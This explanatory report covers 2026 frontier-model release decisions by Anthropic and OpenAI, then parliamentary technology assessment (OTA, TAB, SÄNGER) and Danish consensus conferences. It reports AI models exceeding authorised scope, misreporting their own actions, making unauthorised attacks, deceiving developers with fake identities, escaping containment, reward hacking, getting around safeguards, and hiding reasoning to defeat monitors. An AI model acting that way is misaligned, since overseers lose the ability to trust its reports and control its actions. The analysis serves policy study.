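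Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards collectively. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, seven releases in a row can nearly double the risk ($1.1^7 \approx 1.95$) without any company breaking its own rule.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how well a promise would work or whether a company keeps it, and they involve some subjective judgment. The rating also came before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held models back at some disadvantage to themselves, which suggests that companies with vague rules can still make cautious decisions. But outsiders could not have predicted from the rules when either company would hold a model back.

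| Decision in 2026 | What decided it | Deployment option | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | A leap in hacking ability | Restricted partners | No halt announced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | No public release | Development continued from the same base model |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, by November | Misuse filters below the company's standard | General release paused | A separate decision limited staff use of one model |
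| Anthropic's next model, November | No specific incident; more time for security and alignment | Not trained for at least six weeks | None possible, since the model doesn't exist |

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Defenders who get such a model first can fix some of their flaws before attackers have anything similar.

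*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The evidence therefore supported Anthropic's case for the restriction more strongly on exploiting flaws than on finding them.

In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety. The four months presumably began before the public announcement. He also said that Anthropic had turned away Chinese-controlled companies.

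Anthropic released the model conditionally and widened access once it had better safeguards, which is how a staged release should work. Anthropic also had to decide who should benefit. Organisations in the programme could repair their software months before others, and a capability threshold is no use for choosing between a bank, a hospital and a small charity.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

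OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but abandoned the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported its work to them. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did not always describe its actions accurately and sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission.

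The two faults are worse together. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, its user has a chance to undo the damage. An agent that stays within its instructions but misreports its actions is likely to have less damage to hide. OpenAI also had recent reasons to worry about agents exceeding their limits. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another had accessed an Australian health database.

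OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. Its abilities alone did not rule out a release, since OpenAI had already placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking and released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards. OpenAI compared the new model with the version already on sale, which is a practical standard but shows only that the new model was worse. If the older model was too risky, matching it would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra safe. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and even created fake identities to deceive software developers.

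In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared OpenAI's decision with a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the decision, but carmakers have agreed standards for brakes, and no such standard exists for how often an agent may exceed its instructions. Baronchelli also pointed out that the published information wasn't enough to tell how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI didn't publish the scores or a passing mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

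The decision stopped customers from using GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later versions from it. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards address what users might ask the model to do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of things it did without being asked. The AI researcher Fazl Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the underlying cause in place. Better scores on the same two evaluations would therefore be weaker evidence that the problem was fixed than good results on new ones.

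### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several decisions in an essay, and some news reports conflated them. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a release. Ortutay instead describes a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which Anthropic moved from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives the same account. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.

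Anthropic could not have based the delay on test results, because there was no model to test. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay either, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Of the year's decisions listed above, this is the only one made before training, at the start of the range of deployment options. It shows that a developer can make a go/no-go decision that early, using evidence about its own readiness rather than about the model.

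*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports that Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. In this case a measurement decided the outcome, and the company named the condition for ending the pause, so this was a delay in the strict sense. It also put off the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

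Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait addresses a danger that a decision about public release does not, because a model can help build a more capable successor even if no customer uses it.

How much these delays harm developers is uncertain. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests investors weren't alarmed, although a single day's price can reflect other news.

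### Doubts about unreleased models

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates, who described two main problems. The first is that models trained with rewards get better at cheating to obtain them, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, which defeats monitors that rely on reading it.

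Two dozen sources can show that a serious dispute exists, but not how many employees share the concern, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to use frontier models only internally and sell only products built with their help.

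The report doesn't describe a single release decision, and internal use of unreleased models continued. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a developer can't treat declining to release a model as safe if it keeps the model in-house. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

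If the staff who want to stop training are right, a release review comes too late. A developer would have to decide before training whether it could control the model, and be willing not to train it if it couldn't. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step in that direction, but Amodei presented it as time to prepare for training and gave no sign that the company might decide not to train the model.

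### Acceptable risk and the question of worth

Leaving out the exceptions for what rivals do, a simple version of the frameworks' rule is to release a model $m$ with safeguards $s$ if

$$R(m, s) \le R_{\max}$$

where $R$ is the risk that remains and $R_{\max}$ is the most the developer will accept. Benefits don't appear in it. If one model would help hospitals to diagnose rare diseases and another would mainly write more persuasive advertisements, and both carry the same risk, the rule gives the same answer for both.

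Anthropic goes somewhat beyond this rule. Its Risk Reports are meant to explain whether the company believes that the risks of training or deploying its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". A developer that takes this seriously has to publicly describe and defend the benefits. To judge whether a model is worth having, it would also need to compare the model with the alternatives, including its own previous model, as health technology assessors do with drugs. Looking only at benefits to the world as a whole can also obscure who gains and who loses.

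The range of harms is narrow too, since Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks. The company deals with other harms through its rules for customers and its research on social effects. A model would not reach any of the four thresholds just by making a whole profession redundant.

Companies mostly treat releasing a model as a product decision. They estimate what customers will pay, what the model costs to run and what competitors will offer. These estimates include benefits to buyers and the company but leave out losses to everyone else, unless the law or public anger makes the company pay for them.

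### Why developers limit the question

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how they test safeguards, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds that society either takes or refuses, and sees the question as how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a good reason to study safeguards before deciding, but someone must still compare the benefit with the risk that remains after the best safeguards.

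Amodei also considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. His earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The first reason is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay to the whole field could lead to many deaths, and a fair account of refusing to release a model would have to include them.

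But both reasons are about AI development as a whole, not whether to release a particular model at a particular time. Someone can believe that AI will cure diseases and still doubt that selling a particular model to the public this month would bring cures sooner than giving it only to medical researchers. The argument about authoritarian powers is also a more direct reason to have a capable model than to sell it to everyone.

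Competition is a more practical reason. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally can apply to judgments about a model's worth as well as its risk. If a company withholds a model because it decides society doesn't need it, a rival may sell a similar one a few months later. Amodei expects some rivals to follow good examples, because responsible practices attract staff and customers, but he still wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of dangerous models.

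Narrow rules are also easier to apply. Safety staff can test whether a model helps make a weapon, but they have no comparable test for whether society needs another chatbot, and a framework that tried to cover every effect might cover none of them well. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping the policy focused on its most central measures against catastrophe. This reason is sound for a document about catastrophic risk, but it implies that deciding whether a model is worth releasing needs a separate procedure, with different kinds of evidence and probably different people to weigh it.

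## Technology assessment for parliaments

Some parliaments employ researchers to study a technology's wider social effects, and the choices it leaves open, before members vote on it. This work, called technology assessment, is meant to inform public decisions, and it starts from a different question than most AI evaluation does. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a guide from the European network of such offices, reports that the Danish Board of Technology studied the opportunities a technology offered people and its effects on them, on the environment and on social conditions, but did not see testing how well the technology worked as its job.

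The US Congress began the practice in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its founders worried about damage to the environment, but *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that they mainly wanted technical advice independent of the president's departments. In the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that those departments' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned" (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Legislators who depend on AI developers for information about frontier models are in a similar position.

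### From a request to a report

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had its own office since 1990, known by its German initials as TAB. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, describes how the office he heads carries out its work:

1. About every 18 months, committees and party groups propose topics. They usually send in 40 to 50, and TAB can handle about 12.
2. TAB's staff check the proposals against scientific and practical criteria and draft a list.
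3. The research committee settles the list by consensus, so that the majority can't suppress the minority's topics.
4. TAB commissions papers from outside specialists, evaluates them, and writes a report that usually sets out alternative courses of action and their consequences.
5. The committee approves the report. Approval means only that TAB has fulfilled its commission.
6. Members then debate what to do.

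Politicians therefore control the start and end of a study, while researchers control the work in between. TAB sometimes does a preliminary study to help members narrow a topic, but the members decide what to study. To protect the researchers' work from interference, the Bundestag hires an outside research institute to run TAB on a five-year contract. TAB's head doesn't take instructions from the institute's management either, so the institute can't use TAB to lobby for itself.

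TAB has produced more than 200 reports. Some lead directly to a decision. For example, after a report on nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into the health risks of tiny particles. Most have a less direct influence, especially when a technology is new and the parties have not yet formed a position on it.

### Three offices and two closures

| | OTA (United States) | TAB (Germany) | Danish Board of Technology |
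|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | 1972 to 1995 | Since 1990 | 1986 to 2012, now a private foundation |
| Who does the work | Its own staff, contractors and advisory panels | A research institute under contract, with outside specialists | Its own staff, with experts, interest groups and panels of lay citizens |
| What it gives politicians | Options, with no recommended policy | Options and their consequences | Options or recommendations, depending on the project |

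The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 assessments and other papers. It closed in 1995, after Republicans won both houses of Congress and set out to shrink the government. Closing it saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for the cut, told members that OTA had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work.

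Older complaints had left OTA with few defenders. Its full studies took 18 months on average, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, and some arrived after Congress had already decided. Some Republicans also thought it was biased. Few members had any personal stake in the office. Bütschi and Almeida (2016), in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, say that OTA disappeared in budget bargaining without members noticing, which is an exaggeration because members argued about the closure on the floor of both houses. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. It later turned to its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

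The Danish board also lost its public status in budget bargaining, after the 2011 election. EPTA links the change to a decade in which Danish politics had hardened into left and right blocs. Members from opposing blocs worked together less, and members had less use for independent assessments and requested far fewer hearings. This explanation is plausible, though it comes from the network the board belonged to. The board became a foundation in June 2012 and had to find paying customers for its projects.

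TAB has outlasted several changes of government, and the Bundestag approved its latest contract unanimously in 2023. Grunwald gives much of the credit to the consensus rule. OTA's governing board had equal numbers from each party, but any committee chair could also request a study. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was especially suspicious of studies that the board had neither requested nor reviewed, which fits Grunwald's explanation. However, requiring every party to agree to the list of studies may let a party block one that could reflect badly on a project it supports.

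### Options without a verdict

OTA and TAB both made it a rule to present options and leave the choice to politicians. Grunwald defends this rule by arguing that no scientific method can find the best future, because people want different things from it. Researchers can estimate each option's costs, risks and possible conflicts, but choosing between the options means ranking values, and voters have given that job to politicians. The same reasoning supports not letting AI evaluators decide alone whether to release a system.

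The rule is also meant to keep the trust of every party. Houghton (1995), a Republican who had served on OTA's board, recalls in his tribute *In Memoriam* that the staff took pride in reports cited by both sides of a debate, as happened over the North American Free Trade Agreement. But being cited by both sides is weak evidence of trust. As Bütschi and Almeida observe, politicians may pick out the findings that support what they already think, and a report with several options gives each side something to pick.

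The rule also didn't protect OTA from accusations of bias. In the 1980s it studied President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles and questioned whether the technology would work. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Representative Rush Holt later replied that the shield clearly wouldn't have worked as claimed, and that OTA had simply said so. An office can thus lose one side's trust just by reporting on whether a technology would work, if a big decision depends on the finding.

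OTA also had no champions because it was neutral. John Gibbons, a former OTA director, said in a press article reproduced in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." TAB has a milder form of the same problem. Its balanced reports get little press coverage, and after each election 60% to 80% of the committee's members are new and have usually never heard of it.

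The fates of the three offices don't show whether withholding a verdict builds trust. OTA withheld verdicts and closed, TAB withholds them and is still open, and the Danish board closed although it was free to make recommendations.

Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019), in *Making the invisible visible*, criticise the rule itself. Assessing a technology means judging whether its effects are good or bad for society, which requires some standard of what is good. An office that calls itself neutral still applies a standard when it chooses whom to consult and which effects to study, but it doesn't state or defend it. They think such offices then tend to leave out the question of whether a technology is desirable, because staff regard it as subjective. In some workshops with companies and other organised groups, the discussion was mostly about start-up firms and regulation. When members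 of the public worried that a food was unnatural, developers treated this as a "soft" concern that needed no answer.

These criticisms are convincing about hidden standards, but they don't show that an office should announce a verdict, and Lucivero and colleagues leave that open. An office can withhold its own answer and still ask politicians whether to stop, by listing that option and explaining which values would favour it. The rule avoids that question only when nobody lists stopping as an option or the commission is too narrow to allow it.

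In 1983, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied polygraphs, or lie detectors, for a House committee. The Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to screen government staff with access to secrets, and the committee asked for the scientific evidence on whether they worked. At the committee's request, OTA did not consider privacy, constitutional rights or ethics. It concluded that research had not established the validity of polygraphs for screening. If one in 1,000 employees is leaking secrets and the test is right 95% of the time, testing all 1,000 will probably flag the leaker along with about 50 innocent people.

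Five years later Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that it affected 85% of the tests then given. But the law doesn't cover federal, state or local governments (Samuel Merritt University, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*), so it left alone the use that the committee had asked about. The evidence on screening was no better for government staff than for anyone else. Congress must have weighed other things, such as national security, which the study had not helped it assess.

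### The SÄNGER spaceplane

TAB's study of a German spaceplane did include stopping the programme among its options. In 1988 the research ministry began to fund work on hypersonic flight, with a design called SÄNGER as the guiding concept. A very fast aircraft would take off from a runway in Europe carrying a rocket-powered glider that would continue into orbit. By the end of 1992 the ministry had spent 194 million marks without completing the first phase, and it wanted another 145 million to extend that phase by three years. The Bundestag's research committee had commissioned the study in May 1990, and TAB finished it in June 1992.

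TAB's *Technikfolgen-Abschätzung zum Raumtransportsystem »SÄNGER«* reports that the Sänger space transport system would need at least 20 more years of development. It would be louder than Concorde, so it could probably take off only from nearly uninhabited places, such as parts of the Atlantic coast of Spain and Portugal. Development would cost about 23 billion accounting units (the currency of European space budgets), more than twice the estimate for Europe's next rocket and its crewed glider together.

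SÄNGER looked cheap only if one ignored that sum. At 12 launches a year, each would cost 23 million units to run. Spreading the development cost over 20 years of such launches, without interest, would add

$$\frac{23{,}000 \text{ million}}{12 \times 20} \approx 96 \text{ million}$$

units to each one, about four times the running cost. The cost per launch falls if there are many more launches, so the case for SÄNGER depended on how much space travel people wanted. TAB's researchers pointed out that the programme's goals, such as cheaper, safer and cleaner transport, took the need for transport for granted. They concluded that a craft like SÄNGER had a chance only in a future with missions to the Moon and Mars or power stations in orbit, and that Germans did not agree on wanting such a future.

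The report offered three options for the extension:

1. Suspend the ministry's project funding until politicians had decided what Germany wanted to do in space.
2. Carry on with SÄNGER as the guiding concept.
3. Broaden the research to technologies that several designs could use, and compare the designs.

It also recommended that politicians make the basic decision about space before the far more expensive second phase began, and that they withdraw from the programme if they decided against the expansive future.

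The committee responded in its recommendation to the full chamber, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1993). In January 1993 the committee unanimously rejected the suspension because it would break off important work and lose expertise. It also rejected continuing unchanged, since nobody could assume that other countries would choose SÄNGER. It recommended the broader programme, within the same 145 million marks, and asked the government to settle with its European partners by February 1995 how much spaceflight to pay for. It did not adopt the condition that Germany should leave the programme if the answer was no.

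The assessment probably helped change what the money was for, but the amount stayed the same. Even its influence on that change is hard to isolate, because the committee had already recommended freezing 30 million marks of the programme's funds in September 1991, five months after TAB's preliminary study. Members from different parties agreed on a response to unwelcome findings, which is better evidence of trust than quotations from both sides. However, their reason for rejecting the suspension would count against stopping almost any programme, and it becomes stronger the longer the work goes on.

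Weyer (1999), in *Raumfahrt als Gegenstand der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, says that spacefaring countries commonly reduce technology assessment to a symbolic ritual, and that most studies serve either to justify official policy or to mobilise its critics. The SÄNGER study, for which Weyer wrote a commentary, did better, partly because parliament controlled the programme's budget. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier models, so a parliamentary committee can't stop one by withholding funds.

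### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with steering a technology. Early on, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change has become slow and expensive.

The SÄNGER study came early in development, and TAB's researchers wrote that too much was still unknown about costs, environmental effects and future demand to make a well-founded comparison with rival designs. But development was slow enough to leave years for learning more before the expensive phase.

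Parliaments have much less time to assess frontier models. A developer can train one in months, and people around the world can be using it within days of its release. If a parliament had commissioned a study of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled its launch, the study would arrive in March 2028 at OTA's average speed, more than a year after the model's successor went on sale.

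Testing before release helps with only part of the problem, because a model's effects on jobs, schools or politics remain largely unknown until people use it. Changing course afterwards is hardest when the developer has published the weights. Even if the developer only hosts the model, customers who have built products on it will object to its withdrawal.

Controlling a technology late is difficult but not impossible. American employers had given lie detector tests for decades before Congress banned most such tests. A gradual release also eases the dilemma. A parliamentary office doesn't have to study each version of a model separately, because much of what it learns about, for example, how AI agents affect office work would apply to the next model. But a general study can't replace tests of the particular model, since it would not have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions.

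Assessors can also work faster. According to Grunwald, TAB used to write reports of several hundred pages and has introduced shorter formats over the past ten years. A short report could reach a committee before a vote, but assessors would have less time to commission new research or consult the people affected.

### TAB's work on generative AI

The Bundestag commissioned a study of large language models from TAB in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes how the study explained the technical breakthrough, surveyed possible uses in areas such as education and research, and discussed the models' limits and possible harms. The study came too late to inform the decision to launch ChatGPT, but it could inform rules for the technology.

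Riousset and colleagues' article of December 2025 is mainly about TAB's own use of AI. Since spring 2024, an internal group has tried out AI tools and drawn up guidelines for them. The group asks where a tool is sensible and justifiable, where it is merely "nice-to-have", and where it does more harm than good. It considers what the tool adds to the work, the time saved, legal risks, and social and environmental effects. This is a decision about deployment on a small scale, and one option is not to use the tool. TAB can make that decision because it knows what job it wants done and has the authority to reject a tool.

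*Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports on two of the trials. In one, staff used machine learning to find themes in more than 1.2 million newspaper and social media posts about infrastructure. The results helped them check their own research and find gaps in it, but checking for errors took a long time. Overall, AI had saved them significant time on small repetitive tasks such as translation, but not yet on complex work.

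In the other trial, TAB set up three chatbots to review draft reports, one acting as a scientific board, one as a policy adviser and one as a group of citizens. Staff from several countries' offices tested them in Bern in October 2025. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and hype, but they sometimes added political recommendations that nobody had asked for, which is awkward for an office that leaves recommendations to politicians.

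Neither article covers whether a developer should release a particular frontier model. TAB could hardly take up that question on its own, because members of parliament choose its topics. A committee would have to commission the study, as one did for SÄNGER, and word the request broadly enough to include "do not release" as an option.

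## Consensus conferences and what they changed

Parliamentary offices such as Germany's TAB set out options and leave the choice to politicians. A consensus conference goes further by having a small panel of lay people question experts and agree on written recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology developed the procedure and held 22 conferences from 1987 to 2002, on subjects ranging from fishing to electronic identity cards. Denmark's parliament later restricted several of the technologies that panels had examined, but it is much harder to show that the panels were the reason.

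Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the consensus conference to meetings that began in the United States in 1977, at which experts assessed medical technologies. The Danes gave the leading role to citizens instead.

### How a conference works

Each year the Danish Board asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for topics. According to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), the Board's governors cut more than 100 suggestions to 20, staff wrote a two-page report on each, and the governors chose six or seven projects. One or two of these were usually consensus conferences. According to the Board's own description, reproduced in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, a suitable topic had to matter to society at the time, require expert knowledge, have clear limits, and raise questions on which attitudes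 were unsettled.

UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, gives a 24-week schedule in a manual of participatory methods.

| Weeks before the conference | What happens | Who has most control |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Staff assemble a planning group of five or six experts and interested parties | Organisers |
| 23 | Staff invite 2,000 people, picked at random, to apply | Organisers |
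| 19 | Staff propose a varied panel of applicants | Organisers and planning group |
| 13 | Panel members receive introductory reading | Planning group |
| 11 | First weekend: the panel learns about the topic and picks six to eight themes | Panel, with a facilitator's help |
| 7 | Second weekend: the panel settles its questions | Panel |
| 5 | The planning group decides which experts can answer which questions | Planning group |
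| 0 | The panel hears the experts in public and writes its report | Panel |

The Board's description mentions 1,000 invitations, not 2,000. According to Participedia's *Participatory Consensus Conferences* (2010), the Board considers 120 to 150 applicants for 14 places and looks for a mix of ages, occupations, education and regions. Members are unpaid, but the organisers pay for travel, accommodation and expenses such as child care.

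During the first weekend, the facilitator gradually hands control to the panel. Some organisers have begun by asking members to discuss their basic values, so they would understand one another's positions later. Some members resisted because they didn't yet know each other well enough to reveal their most personal beliefs. After the weekend, staff look up the factual questions that nobody could answer at the time.

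The conference usually lasts three days. On the first, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions, often for six to eight hours. On the second, the panel cross-examines them, and the audience may also ask questions. The panel then writes its report in private. It discusses a first draft late in the evening, small groups rework the answers, and the writing often continues into the early morning. Some organisers add a fourth day to avoid the late night. On the last day, the panel reads its report aloud to the experts, politicians and press. The experts may correct factual errors but cannot change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the report to members of parliament, along with the experts' written contributions.

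Klüver (2025) says in *The Consensus Conference* that the citizens control every phase, including the framing of the topic and the choice of witnesses. The schedule supports this for the questions and the report, but less well for the rest. The organisers choose the topic, and the planning group checks the reading material. The panel says what kinds of expert it wants, but mostly has to choose from names that others have collected.

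A conference takes about a year to organise, and even the faster schedule of six to seven months is slow for judging a single version of a frontier model. The cost is harder to establish. Around 2001 the Board received about 13 million kroner a year ($1.7 million) and spent a third of it on technology assessment of all kinds, so a conference must have cost well under 4 million kroner. Danish medical consensus conferences, a related format, cost 300,000 to 350,000 kroner each (about $50,000) in 1989, without fees for the participants.

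### What the panel has to agree on

The Board's panels tried to find wording that every member could accept. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) distinguishes this from a majority vote and from negotiation. Members are supposed to keep talking until they reach a shared understanding.

The UNU-CRIS manual includes no vote in this procedure and no set way to record a minority view. A member who disagrees can try to persuade the others, accept softer wording, or reject the sentence. This matters most for a yes-or-no question. Suppose two of 14 members will never accept an unconditional yes, and two others will never accept an unconditional no. All 14 can then agree only on a conditional answer, such as "yes, if the government monitors it" or "not yet".

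### Decisions that followed the Danish conferences

The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament decided afterwards not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the conferences of the late 1980s influenced this decision. But Marris and Joly (1999) point out in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that campaign groups had started a public debate before the panel met. Parliament had also recently passed a law on gene technology. Members were therefore already paying attention to the subject. Their decision was also narrower than a ban, since it withheld public money from one kind of research in one programme.

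In 1989 a Danish panel considered food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and insects in food. Parliament then adopted a policy against it, with an exception for dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy. The exception suggests that politicians considered uses separately rather than simply rejecting the technology. However, the order of events doesn't show what they would have decided without a conference.

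The evidence for influence is better on medical testing at work, where a panel's demand was followed by a matching law. The Board credits its conferences with helping bring about a ban on the use of gene tests in hiring and insurance. According to Participedia, a panel took a strong stand against compulsory blood tests for job applicants, and Parliament discussed the subject and in 1992 banned employers from requiring such tests, "partly due to the consensus conference". The two accounts probably concern the same law, although they describe the tests differently. But both rely on the Board, since the Participedia entry draws on an interview with one of the Board's project managers.

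In September 1995, a panel of 11 people met for four days to give a lay view of gene therapy, which treats disease by altering genes in a patient's cells, and to consider whether Denmark should allow it (Participedia). Experts, citing Danish practice, told them that nobody could patent a medical treatment. European law does bar patents on methods of treatment, but it allows them on products used in treatment. A panel that heard only about the bar could easily underestimate how much companies would control the therapy and its price.

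Timing alone doesn't show that a conference influenced parliament. The Board chose topics of current interest, so parliament was likely to act on some of them whatever the panels said. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 22 conferences had no influence but had a 15% chance of coming shortly before a decision its panel would have liked. About three would then look successful by coincidence. The successes that supporters cite most often also come from the first few years. Showing influence would require evidence from inside parliament, such as members who changed their position after reading a report.

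### What members of parliament thought

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, looked for evidence of this kind through in-depth interviews and a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament. He also reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences.

Participedia gives figures from a European study of the same question, probably Joss's. It found that 75% of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of the members who knew about them thought that conferences sometimes led to parliamentary discussions or initiatives such as laws. If these answers were typical of all 179 members, about 134 knew about the conferences, 67 had attended one, and 17 thought they sometimes had these effects.

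These are opinions, and they could understate or overstate the conferences' influence. A politician may forget where an argument came from, or may credit a conference with a decision the party had already made. Still, 13% is low, given that a single debate would count. Lack of interest can't fully explain it, since so many members had attended.

Joss concludes that public participation should support elected institutions' own assessment of technology, not replace it. He also thinks participation is more likely to be effective when it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. If so, the earlier campaign in the 1987 case may have helped the panel to have an effect, because people outside parliament were ready to use its conclusions. The campaign also makes the panel's separate effect hard to measure.

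### Denmark, Canada and Australia in 1999

By the end of 1999, organisers had held at least 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark, 10 of them on genetically modified organisms in food and farming. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared three conferences on food biotechnology, held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999, and concluded that the model "travels well". The Australian conference was the country's first, according to newDemocracy's *Consensus Conferences*, so a country did not need Denmark's experience with the model to run one.

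That conclusion is about whether the procedure works, which is easier to show than whether a government will act on the result. The Danish panel of 14 asked for very strict regulation but not a complete ban, according to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020). It wanted tight controls on risks to health and the environment, full information for consumers, protection against monopolies, and access to modified plants for developing countries. It also wanted more public research, so that regulators would know as much as the manufacturers. Participedia has no information on whether any of these recommendations became Danish policy.

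On the question of need, the Danish panel thought that modified foods offered few or no direct advantages at the time. It also thought that advantages might emerge as the technology developed, and that this was a reason to regulate the technology and keep it available. The majority of Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board later wanted to ban a modified maize because it saw similarly little present benefit. Groups can therefore agree that a product has little present value but disagree about whether to refuse it.

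### Small panels

Fourteen people are too few to represent a country. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, the chance that a randomly drawn panel of 14 has no member from it is

$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$$

or nearly one in four. If the public is evenly divided on a question, there is about an 18% chance that a random panel will split at least 10 to 4 one way or the other. Consensus conferences also recruit volunteers, so people with little free time or little interest in technology are probably underrepresented even when the organisers balance age and education.

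Klüver replies that the panel should be diverse, not representative. On this view, a conference shows what a varied group thinks important after learning about a subject, rather than estimating public opinion. This is a good defence of the panel's reasons and questions, since an argument can be sound whether or not most people share it. It is less convincing as a defence of the panel's verdict, because if a government wants to know whether the public would accept a technology, it matters whether another 14 people would give the same answer. UNU-CRIS suggests holding several conferences when organisers need broadly representative opinions, but this would multiply the cost.

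Some politicians also doubt that lay people can judge technical subjects well. *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver, 1998), which discusses a 1992 panel, says that lay people do "as fine a job as an ethicist could" and have political credibility that no single academic can match. The survey of Danish politicians suggests that this credibility often wasn't enough to make parliament act.

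### Framing by the organisers

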